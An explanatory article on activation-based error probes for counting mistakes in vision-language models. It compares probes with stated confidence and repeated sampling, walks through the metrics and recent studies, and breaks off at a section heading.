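# Activation-based error probes: whether they carry over to new datasets and models, and how they compare with stated confidence and repeated sampling

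## The question, and the three ways of detecting an error

An error probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is wrong. Researchers have built error probes for language models that do arithmetic or answer factual questions, and more recently for vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and answer in text. A wrong answer from these models usually looks like a right one. A program that could detect wrong answers could withhold them, have the model try again, or send the question to a person.

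In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (July 2026), El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues found that error probes can detect counting errors in four small VLMs. But they trained and tested each probe on one model and one dataset, and did not compare it with two simpler methods: asking the model how confident it is, and asking it the same question several times. It is still unclear whether a probe works on datasets and models it wasn't trained on, and whether it is worth the effort of building.

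Suppose a vision-language model (VLM) receives a picture of seven circles on a white background and the question "How many circles are there?" It answers "8". How could someone who doesn't know the true count detect the error?

An error probe works from the numbers that the model computed on its way to the "8". It boils them down to one score, say 0.83, which means that answers with activations like these are probably wrong. Verbalized confidence is a confidence level that the model states in words or numbers when asked. Here the user might ask "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" and get "90", in which case the method misses the error. Self-consistency needs repeated answers: the user puts the question ten times, with some randomness switched on in how the model picks its words, and takes the share that agree. If six answers are "8", three are "7" and one is "9", then "8" has a self-consistency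 of 0.6, and a careful user would look again. If all ten are "8", the agreement is perfect and the answer is still wrong. That is a self-consistent error, and no amount of further sampling is likely to expose it. (The scores in this example are invented.)

### Activations and probes

A VLM cuts the image into patches and the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each patch and token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from the others. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token; many papers call it a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token and uses those probabilities to choose the next token of its answer.

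A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p(wrong) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation, and w and b are what the probe learns. Real activations often have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. With x = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.6, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. The probe therefore estimates a 62% chance that this answer is wrong.

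To find good values for w and b, the builder runs the model on many images whose true count is known and saves one activation per image. They label each activation 1 if the model's count is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training then adjusts w and b until scores are high for activations labelled 1 and low for those labelled 0. Training needs enough examples of both, and errors are hard to collect when the model rarely makes them. The builder also needs the model's weights, because the activations exist only on the machine that runs the model.

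A count probe can use the same activations to predict either the true count or the count that the model will state. A difference between the two predictions is a sign of an error.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector scores five answers. The two wrong answers get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right answers get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. Two wrong answers and three right ones make 6 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores above all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 scores above two of them but below the one at 0.7. The detector therefore orders 5 of the 6 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

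F1 depends on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an answer as wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags the answers scored 0.9 and 0.7. Only one of these is wrong, so precision is 1/2. The detector has caught one of the two wrong answers, so recall is also 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.5. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector flags three answers, including both wrong ones, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. AUROC is still 0.83 because the detector itself has not changed.

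F1 also depends on how common errors are, which matters for interpreting the counting results, because El-Shangiti and colleagues report them as F1. A detector that flags every answer is useless, and its AUROC is always 0.5. On the team's images with one colour and one shape, the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, gets about 24% of the counts right, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.87. Qwen3-VL-8B gets about 91% right on the same images, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of only 0.17. An F1 of 0.85 would therefore be impressive for Qwen3-VL-8B but no better than flagging everything for InternVL2-1B.

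### Four things "generalise" can mean

When someone claims that a probe generalises, they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

The mildest claim is that the probe works on new images of the same kind. The builder trains it on most of the circle pictures and tests it on the rest. Almost every probing experiment includes this test, and a probe that failed it would be useless.

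A new dataset is a harder test. The model and the question stay the same, but a probe trained on drawn circles now has to judge the model's counts of apples in photographs. If the probe had relied on some feature of the drawings that happened to correlate with errors, it would fail here.

A new task also changes the kind of question the model answers, so a probe trained on counting errors might have to flag wrong sums or wrong capital cities. Success would suggest that the model carries some general signal of being wrong, which is a much bigger claim than that it carries a signal of counting errors.

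The weights w cannot be tested on a new model as they are. The two models' activations may differ in length, in which case w cannot be applied at all. Even if the lengths match, the number at a given position in one model's activation has no particular relation to the number at the same position in the other's.

Testing a trained probe on new data is also different from testing the procedure used to train it. El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated their procedure on CountBench, a set of real photographs, and it worked there too, but they trained new probes on the photographs. This is good evidence for the procedure, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained on drawn shapes would work on the photographs, which nobody tested. The team lists the transfer of their synthetic data to real-world settings as unverified in their limitations.

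Some evidence suggests that a probe can at least work beyond the range of counts it saw in training. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a tiny VLM from scratch and taught it to count black stones on Go boards with at most 49 of them. They then trained a probe on the same range to decide whether each point of the board held a black stone, and added up its decisions. The sum stayed correct up to 120 stones, while the model's own answers fell to 0% correct as soon as a board held more than 49. So the activations still contained the information that would expose the error, in a form that a simple probe could use. The result is encouraging but narrow. Detecting a single stone is easier than predicting an error, the team had sized the stones to match the patches the model cuts the image into, and the dataset and model stayed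 the same throughout.

### Cheaper to set up, or cheaper to run

Asking for confidence and sampling several answers are easy to set up, because they need only chat access, with no weights or labelled examples. Choosing a sensible threshold does take some labelled answers, as does measuring how good any detector is. An error probe needs the weights and a labelled set before it can score anything. For drawn images, the program that places the circles can supply the labels automatically. For real images, somebody has to count. For mechanical drawings, Li, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*, recruited four graduate students to count and accepted a number directly only when at least three of the four had arrived at it.

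At run time, though, a probe needs far less computation than repeated sampling. The model computes its activations anyway, and a simple probe adds a few thousand multiplications to the billions that the model performs for each token. Stated confidence requires a short extra reply. Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, which adds up when the model reasons before it answers. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) recorded a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens for each count that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made from an image, and 3,146 when the image held 150 dots. Ten samples would take about 4,800 tokens in the ordinary case and more than 31,000 for the 150-dot image.

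Which of these requirements matter depends on the user. There is little reason to train a probe to check a few hundred answers once, but good reason to try it when running the same model on millions of similar images.

### Why counting, and how well models count in late 2026

Counting suits this kind of experiment because a count is unambiguously right or wrong. With free-form questions, somebody has to judge whether "the Big Apple" matches "New York", and every misjudgment puts a false label into the probe's training data. Experimenters can also make as many images as they like and change one thing at a time. El-Shangiti and colleagues varied colour and shape separately while keeping the number of objects between one and nine. Pang and colleagues scattered varying numbers of white stones among the black ones so that a model could not infer the count from the total area covered.

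A correct total does not prove that the model counted the right things. Li and colleagues show a model that missed one symbol in a drawing, counted an unrelated one instead, and so reached the correct number. That answer would be labeled correct in an error probe's training data.

On clean pictures with few objects, the strongest models now seldom miscount. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (February 2026) gave CountBench scores of 97.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, 96.54% for Baidu's own model and 88.88% for GPT-5. Those are a developer's figures, but independent ones from October are fairly close. On photographs with two to ten objects, Jia and colleagues measured 92.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of nine models. On drawings of up to 60 dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash got all 50 images right and GPT-5 mini got 48%. Accuracy varies widely between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash stays at or above 80% up to about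 150 dots, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest model in the July probing study, does so only up to six.

Models do worse on crowded scenes. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, the best model in the same comparison reached 52%, and past 60 objects the strongest fell to about 20%. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, July 2026) tested more than 20 models on 20 kinds of counting question. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B had the best average, 76.9%. On canvases densely packed with symbols, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 49%, and most of the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) stayed below 10%.

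Accuracy also drops when the model has to work out what it should count. Li and colleagues reported in November that, on floor plans, circuit diagrams and molecular structures, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 54.1% and Claude Opus 5 51.9%. These scores probably understate what the models can do, since the team ran Claude with extended reasoning off and GPT at medium effort; Deng and colleagues found that turning such reasoning on added 10.6 to 15.4 points for the Qwen3.5 models. But models can still do badly at full effort. For *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran 40 models at their strongest settings in October, on scenes with mirrors and glass, where one cat may appear twice. Each image came with about seven related questions, and one wrong answer failed the whole group. By this strict measure, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 13.36% of the groups right and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's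 flagship, got 3.38%, while people got 95.98%.

So a strong model still makes plenty of counting errors worth detecting, mostly on dense or confusing images. The July probes were trained on small models and on images with at most nine objects. On images that easy, a leading model would give very few wrong answers to train a probe on.

Outsiders cannot build probes for many of the leading models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve their flagship models over the internet and return only text, without the activations. The companies can train probes on their own systems, but everyone else must rely on stated confidence and repeated sampling. Outsiders can still probe some models that count well. Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, which came out ahead of every closed model in the July comparison, so anyone with enough hardware can read its activations.

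## Training an error probe on a counting dataset

El-Shangiti and colleagues adapted a method that Sun, Stolfo and Sachan built to detect mistakes in addition (*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, 2025). Anyone with a model's weights and about a thousand labelled images can repeat the procedure.

### The images, the models and the labels

A program drew most of the images. Each shows one to nine circles, squares or triangles on a white background, all the same size and never overlapping. The team made four sets of 1,170 images. In one set, all the objects in an image share a colour and a shape. In the other three, the colour, the shape or both vary from object to object. Every count from one to nine appears equally often. The team trained on 80% of each set and tested on the remaining 234 images. One test image therefore changes accuracy by 0.43 percentage points, and some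 of the differences the team reports are about that small.

The photographs come from CountBench, which *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced. It contains 540 pictures from the web, 60 for each count from two to ten. El-Shangiti and colleagues removed the images with more than nine objects and used half of the rest for training. CountBench has no pictures of a single object. Its pictures with higher counts more often show simple flat collections, such as a sheet of icons, than real scenes, so a probe could learn to estimate the count from the kind of picture.

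The four models were InternVL2-1B, InternVL2-4B, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, where the last number is the approximate size in billions of parameters. Each model was asked "How many object(s) are in this image?" and told to output only the count. It always gave its most probable answer.

The team saved the activation at the last token of the prompt, at every layer. At that point the model has processed the image and the question but has not started its answer, so a probe on this activation predicts an error before the model makes it. Each activation gets three labels: the true count, the count the model then stated, and the error label. If the model answers "8" to a picture of seven circles, the labels are 7, 8 and 1.

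### Four probes that read a count

The team trained four types of count probe. In the formulas below, x is the activation, and the w's, W's and b's are learned parameters.

The linear probe computes a single number and rounds it:

count = w · x + b

This works only if the activations for one object, two objects and so on lie in order along one direction, at roughly even distances.

The logistic probe has a separate list of weights for each count and picks the count with the highest score:

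count = the i for which wᵢ · x is largest

It doesn't need the counts to lie in order. Each count only has to differ from the others in some direction.

The circular probe arranges the counts like the hours on a clock. It turns the activation into two coordinates and converts their angle into a count:

θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x), count = 10θ / 2π

The function atan2 gives the angle of a point from its vertical and horizontal coordinates. Each step in the count is 36 degrees. If the coordinates are −0.95 and −0.31, the angle is about 252 degrees and the count is 252/36 = 7. Sun and colleagues chose a circle because the digits of a sum lay roughly on one in their model's activations.

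The MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units:

count = the i for which entry i of W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ is largest

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine features in ways the simpler probes cannot.

For an activation of 2,000 numbers, the circular probe has 4,000 weights, the logistic probe 18,000 and the MLP more than a million. A probe as large as the MLP might learn to compute the count from visual details in the activation, so its success alone would not show that the model had computed the count. But the circular and logistic probes did about as well as the MLP, with all three above 80% F1. El-Shangiti and colleagues take this as evidence that the activation already contains the count. Only the linear probe did poorly, especially in later layers.

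The team trained every probe at every layer, repeated this with three random seeds, and kept the layer with the highest F1 on held-out images. The paper mentions a validation set for this choice, but describes only training and test sets for the drawn images. If the test images were also used to choose the layer, the scores are somewhat too high, because the best of dozens of layers scores well partly by chance. Using separate images to train the probe, pick the layer and score it would avoid this problem.

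Probes for the true count score best at earlier layers than probes for the stated count, which peak near the final layer. So information about the correct count is available well before the model forms its answer.

### From two counts to an error flag

The most direct of the team's four detectors is an MLP trained on the error label. It never estimates a count at all.

Two other detectors, Logistic-Separately and Circular-Separately, each compare two probes of the same type, one trained on true counts and the other on stated counts. If the probes disagree, the detector flags an error. For the picture of seven circles, the true-count probe should give 7 and the stated-count probe 8, so the detector flags an error.

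Circular-Jointly trains two circular probes together and passes the difference between their angles through the sigmoid function:

p = σ(θ₁ − θ₂)

This training uses only the error label, so θ₁ need not represent the true count or θ₂ the stated one. Any two angles will do if their difference separates wrong answers from right ones.

A detector that compares two counts has the advantage that it also suggests what the right answer might be. Its drawback is that it gives only a yes or a no, so a user can't adjust a threshold or rank answers from most to least suspicious. A builder could get a graded score from a pair of logistic probes by using the probabilities they assign to each count:

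score = 1 − Σᵢ p_true(i) · p_stated(i)

Suppose the true-count probe assigns a probability of 0.7 to seven and 0.3 to eight, while the stated-count probe assigns 0.1 to seven and 0.9 to eight. The products for each count sum to 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34, so the score is 1 − 0.34 = 0.66.

The stated-count probe is needed only to catch an error before the model answers. Once the model has answered "8", a user could compare that number with the true-count probe's output. The team doesn't report how well this simpler version works.

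### Detector scores by model family

The detectors' F1 was nearly perfect on the two InternVL2 models and lower on the two Qwen3-VL models. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3-VL models made too few errors for the detectors to learn from. On drawings with one shape in different colours, Qwen3-VL-8B got 92% of the test images right. At that rate, its 936 training images would contain about 72 errors, compared with about 657 for InternVL2-1B. But F1 also rises with the error rate, so the gap doesn't show that the detectors were better on InternVL2. The team also suspects that detectors trained on the image encoder, which processes the picture before any text, recognise crowded scenes rather than errors.

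On InternVL2-1B, the stated-count probes reached only 60–65% F1, yet the error detectors exceeded 90%. The team suggests this may be because it is easier to read from the activations whether the model errs than what it will say. A detector that compares two counts can also be right when one of them is misread. If there are seven circles, the model answers "5" and the stated-count probe reads 4, the detector still correctly flags an error because 4 differs from 7. A misreading mostly leads to a wrong result when the model is right, and InternVL2-1B is right only about a quarter of the time.

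### Asking the model again

The team then used the detectors to decide when to ask the model a second time. If the detector estimated at least a 0.5 probability that an answer was wrong, the team gave the model the image and question again, along with its previous answer and the words "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:".

The two baselines were Always Reprompt, which uses the second question on every image, and Random-K, which uses it on as many images as the detector flagged, chosen at random. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent. The rows for drawings average the four sets.

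| Model | Images | One attempt | Always Reprompt | Random-K | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | Drawings | 26.0 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| InternVL2-4B | Drawings | 39.3 | 46.8 | 44.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Drawings | 68.7 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Drawings | 82.3 | 87.1 | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| InternVL2-1B | CountBench | 40.2 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| InternVL2-4B | CountBench | 51.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
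| Qwen3-VL-2B | CountBench | 72.9 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CountBench | 79.9 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 88.6 |

The paper reports a gain of up to 15.6 points, and the average gain on the drawings is 5.3, but some of this comes from asking twice. The largest gain was for InternVL2-4B on drawings with mixed colours and shapes, where accuracy rose from 34.6% to 50.2%. Asking again about the same number of randomly chosen images (Random-K) raised it to 45.7%, so using the detector to choose the images added only about 4.5 points. Over all the drawings, the detector beat Random-K by 3.5 points on average. It was ahead in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, which is good evidence that it picks out wrong answers better than chance.

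Always Reprompt is harder to beat, doing better than the detector in seven of the 20 combinations and tying in one. In the 15.6-point case it reached 50.9%, slightly more than the detector. The detector won most clearly with InternVL2-1B on the drawings, by 4.6 to 8.3 points. Reprompting this model on every image gained little overall because it also changed correct answers to wrong ones. With the Qwen3-VL models, the two methods were never more than 0.7 points apart.

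The detector can still save computation. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely errs on the drawings, so a good detector can match Always Reprompt with few second questions. InternVL2-1B gets about three quarters of the answers wrong, so a good detector has to flag most answers and saves much less.

Even when a flag was correct, the second attempt usually failed. On the drawings, InternVL2-1B corrected 8% to 17% of the errors that the detectors caught. A model that was told its answer was "definitely wrong" and picked one of the other eight counts at random would be right 12.5% of the time. So InternVL2-1B's improvement may come from a good detector and a new guess, without any recounting. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, well above the rate for guessing.

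The wording of the second prompt also affected the gain. For InternVL2-1B, one version begins "I made an error in my previous count" and continues with a promise to recount step by step. It raised the gain from 6.9 to 16.7 points on drawings with one colour and mixed shapes, but lowered it from 10.0 to 4.5 on drawings with one colour and one shape. The choice of detector made less difference. Logistic-Separately gave the largest gain in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and drawn set, but nearly always by less than a point.

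El-Shangiti and colleagues also found that detectors with a higher F1 led to larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Some of this correlation is expected regardless of detector quality, because a model that makes many errors has more room to improve and its detectors also get a higher F1.

If the goal is a correct count, the builder could skip the second question and use the true-count probe's number. Three of the four probe types predicted the true count with an F1 above 80%, while InternVL2-1B, re-prompted with the best prompt, averaged at most 39% accuracy on any of the drawn sets. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the gap is large. The probe is then, however, a separate counter for drawn shapes, which a simple image-processing program could also count. It is only worth having if it also works on images that are harder to label.

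### Comparing the probe with entropy

The closest thing to a rival detector in the study is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is about 0.1 if the model gives one count a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, and about 2.2 if it spreads its probability evenly over nine counts. Flagging answers with high entropy requires no training, but it requires access to the output probabilities.

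The team compared entropy with a probe as ways to decide when to ask again. The paper doesn't name the model for this comparison, but the starting accuracies exactly match those of InternVL2-1B. Both methods used the prompt containing a promise to recount step by step. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each method and for asking again about every image with the same prompt.

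| Drawings | First accuracy | Entropy | Probe | Always Reprompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed colours, mixed shapes | 27.35% | −1.71 | +7.26 | −4.70 |
| Mixed colours, one shape | 29.49% | +1.71 | +8.55 | −5.56 |
| One colour, mixed shapes | 22.65% | +6.41 | +16.24 | +4.70 |
| One colour, one shape | 23.93% | −3.42 | +4.70 | −5.55 |

The probe was more accurate on every set, by 6.8 to 9.8 percentage points. With 234 test images per set, that is 16 to 23 more correct answers, too many to dismiss as noise.

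But the comparison is weak evidence of how well entropy could do with a better threshold. El-Shangiti and colleagues don't state what threshold they used or how many answers it flagged. With this prompt, asking about every image lowered accuracy on three of the four sets, so a threshold that flags too many answers would do badly even if entropy ranked the answers well. Comparing the two by AUROC would have avoided this problem.

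### Steering the model towards the true count

A probe can find information in an activation even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the count information affects the answer, the team changed InternVL2-1B's activations and checked whether its counts changed.

The change relies on the weights of the logistic true-count probe. Let w_true be its weights for the true count and w_stated its weights for the count the model originally gave. The team computed a direction from one to the other and added a multiple of it to the activation:

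u = (w_true − w_stated) / ‖w_true − w_stated‖

x_new = x + α · RMS(x) · u

RMS(x) is the typical size of the numbers in x, and α sets the strength of the push. On drawings with mixed colours and shapes, moderate pushes raised accuracy from about 27% to nearly 46%. On two other sets, accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points. Pushes in random directions did not help and usually lowered accuracy. Very strong pushes in the probe's direction also lowered it. So the direction the probe found influences the model's answer.

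This method computes the direction from the true answer, so it doesn't test error detection. If the picture has seven circles and the model said "8", the experimenter has to know that the true count is seven to push towards it. If the model was already right, w_true and w_stated are identical and the formula gives no direction.

The word "misaligned" in the paper's title comes from another analysis, a comparison of the directions used by true-count probes and stated-count probes. A score of 1 means both rely on the same directions, and 0 means the directions are at right angles. Circular and MLP probes scored close to 0. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the correct count but connects it only weakly to its answer. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a control comparing two probes trained on identical labels from different random starts. Those might also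 score low, because an activation with thousands of numbers may hold the same information in many directions.

### What the study did not test

The team didn't test any trained probe on another dataset or another model. They could have tested probes across datasets without drawing new images, by training one on each of the four drawn sets and testing it on the other three, which makes 12 tests per model.

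They also didn't include verbalized confidence or self-consistency as baselines. Verbalized confidence would have required one more question per image, and self-consistency would have required new runs, because a model that always gives its most probable answer gives the same answer every time.

### Other evidence that the count is there

An error probe has more information to use if the model's activations contain the right count even when its answer is wrong. Other researchers have found signs of this with different models and images.

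Pang and colleagues, whose tiny model counted stones on Go boards, also tested Qwen3-VL-32B on small boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy dropped sharply beyond five stones and was close to zero by 15. But a probe for stones at each point of the board gave totals that were off by less than 0.1 on average. In the tiny model, they also blanked out the activations of one to five stones that the probe had found, on boards the model could count. The tiny model's answer fell by exactly the number of stones removed, so it uses these activations when it counts.

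Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, traced many errors to the output layer, which turns the final activation into a word. Retraining only that layer improved accuracy on drawn shapes by up to 21%. The activations that reached the layer had not changed, so they must already have held information about the count that the original layer did not use.

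In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) asked models to count repeated actions, such as exercises, in video clips. The dataset has 42,233 clips with one to 20 repetitions each. Of these, 32,233 were cut from real exercise videos and 10,000 are animations, such as a flashing disc or a swinging pendulum. They trained logistic probes to predict the count, using 1,000 clips each for Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes used the same final activation that the output layer uses to produce the answer. Because the output layer is also linear, the probes had no more power to extract the count than the model's own last step.

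The gap was largest on animations with 14 to 20 repetitions, where neither model ever came within one of the true count. The probes did so 91.3% of the time for Cosmos-Reason2-8B and 93.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B. But Qwen3-VL-8B received only 16 frames of each four-second animation, which is too few to count 20 flashes. Its probe may instead have recognised the pattern that each speed of flashing leaves in those frames. Because all the animations are the same length, the speed determines the count.

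The results on real videos are more convincing, particularly for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, which received four frames per second. On clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the model's answer was within one of the true count 19.4% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the probe. On clips with 7 to 13 repetitions, the model scored 40.7% and the probe 39.7%. Khoshnoodi and Bargal made sure that no source video supplied clips for both training and testing, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a particular video.

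They also tested simpler explanations for the probe's accuracy. A probe trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, but predicting the count from length alone gave an average error of 57% of the true count, compared with 30% for the probe. After they adjusted for length, the probe's counts still correlated with the true counts at 0.71, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers. Some of the probe's advantage over the model's answers may still come from its 1,000 labelled examples, since the model had none and tended to default to certain numbers, such as 10.

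Khoshnoodi and Bargal did not train an error detector. Comparing their probe's count with the model's answer would give one, but for Cosmos-Reason2-8B on real video, the probe's count is off by about 2.5 repetitions on average, so the detector would often flag correct answers.

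## Asking the model how confident it is

Asking a model how confident it is takes one extra line of text, so it is the obvious first method to compare with an error probe. But there are several ways to ask, and a model can seem sure of an answer under one wording but not another.

### Three ways to ask

The cheapest way is to request the count and the confidence in one reply:

> How many circles are in this image? Write the count. On the next line, write the probability, from 0 to 100, that this count is exactly right. Write nothing else.

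The word "exactly" is important for counting. Without it, a score of 90 for the answer "8" might just mean that the true count is near eight.

The user can also ask afterwards, in a new request that contains the image, the question and the answer:

> How many circles are in this image? Your answer was 8. What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that this count is exactly right? Reply with a number only.

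The model then has to process the image a second time, and its reply isn't always usable. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) used a prompt of this kind on VLMs, and 4% to 11% of the replies contained no number, typically because the model wrote something like "somewhat confident". The study left those answers out of its analysis of stated confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave answers without a usable score a default of 50 out of 100. A default is fairer when comparing stated confidence with a probe, because the probe has to score every answer.

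The third method is P(True). The model sees its own answer and judges it:

> How many circles are in this image? Proposed answer: 8. Is this exactly right? Reply True or False.

The user reads the probability of each possible reply rather than the word the model outputs. If "True" has a probability of 0.54 and "False" 0.36, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. A model may split its probability over several spellings of a reply, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants with capital letters or a leading space.

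Asking a model to type its confidence as a number requires only chat access, so it works even when the token probabilities needed for P(True) are unavailable. According to *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), stated confidence became a research topic partly because hosted models began returning only text. Anyone who can train a probe has the model's weights and can compute P(True) too, which makes it a natural baseline for probes. Orgad and colleagues used it as one in 2024.

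Reading the probability matters because the model's typed verdict on its own answers is usually favourable. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Google's Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked it to judge each one "Y" or "N". It approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Used as an error detector, the typed letter would have an AUROC of about 0.65. The probability of "Y" could separate the model's less certain approvals from its more certain ones.

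### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It discriminates if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Error detection depends mainly on discrimination, which AUROC measures by treating lower confidence as a stronger sign of error.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

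ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. The invented example below has five answers and two possible sets of scores.

| Answer | Overconfident score | Two-value score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 99 | 100 |
| Right | 98 | 50 |
| Right | 97 | 50 |
| Wrong | 96 | 50 |
| Wrong | 95 | 50 |

The overconfident score is badly calibrated. It averages 97%, but only 60% of the answers are right, so its ECE is 0.37. Yet both wrong answers score below all three right ones, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1.

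The two-value score is perfectly calibrated. The answer at 100 is right, and half of the four answers at 50 are right, so its ECE is 0. But it ranks poorly. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, it orders two correctly and ties on the other four. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (2 + 4 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.67. No threshold can separate the right and wrong answers at 50, so a user who wants to catch either error has to check all four.

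Someone with labelled answers can correct the overconfident score by learning that answers scored 97 are right about 60% of the time. This kind of rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. It also cannot break the ties in the two-value score.

With access to token probabilities, a user can break many ties by reading the probability of each digit that the model might have typed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the reply with "0." and computes

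c = Σ_d P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05)

over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose the model types "9" for two different images. For one, the probabilities are 0.9 for "9" and 0.1 for "8", which gives c = 0.94. For the other they are 0.6 and 0.4, and c is 0.91. The typed scores are equal, but the second answer now ranks as more doubtful.

### How well stated confidence ranks trivia answers

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of the 7,227 trivia questions correctly. After each answer, in the same reply, it chose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each paired with a probability range. This stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens did about as well, at 0.76. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.20 for the average log-probability.

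Stated confidence also contained information that the token probabilities did not. Among the wrong answers, it predicted fairly well which ones the model would later reject when asked to check them (AUROC 0.74), while token probabilities did no better than guessing (0.48). The two scores may therefore be more useful together. Dang and colleagues combined them for multimodal models, using a small logistic formula fitted on labelled answers, and report that this detected wrong answers better than either score alone.

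A linear probe on Gemma's activations at the newline right after its answer predicted whether the model would type "Y" or "N" when asked to check that answer, with an AUROC of 0.986, even though the newline came before the request to check. The probe predicts Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct, and Gemma marked 68% of its wrong answers as correct.

### The same question in different words

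An AUROC of 0.74 would make stated confidence competitive with a probe, but smaller models do worse and their scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of six sets of trivia and mathematics problems. They asked for confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero.

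If all three measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions similarly. Before the experiment, the team set 0.60 as the minimum rank correlation. The number and the labels correlated at 0.13, the labels and the choice to answer at 0.25, and the number and the choice at −0.07.

Stated confidence hardly varied, and was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model with 90% confidence should never pass. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or higher.

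The scores are tightly bunched, which probably explains some of the low correlations. All the models also come from one family. Still, stated confidence may perform poorly under one prompt because of the wording, so anyone using it as a baseline should try several wordings on a separate set of images.

The study also shows how ECE can mislead. On 842 questions for which the team had every signal, and after recalibration, the labels had an ECE of 0.037 and agreement among ten sampled answers had 0.070. By that measure, stated confidence was nearly twice as good. But most of its recalibrated scores stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, which keeps ECE low without telling right answers from wrong. The team therefore also measured resolution:

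resolution = Σ_b (n_b / n) · (accuracy_b − overall accuracy)²

Resolution is high when some bins contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones. At 28% accuracy, a perfect detector would have a resolution of about 0.20. Stated confidence reached 0.032, and agreement among samples reached 0.064.

### Why the stated number can miss what the activations contain

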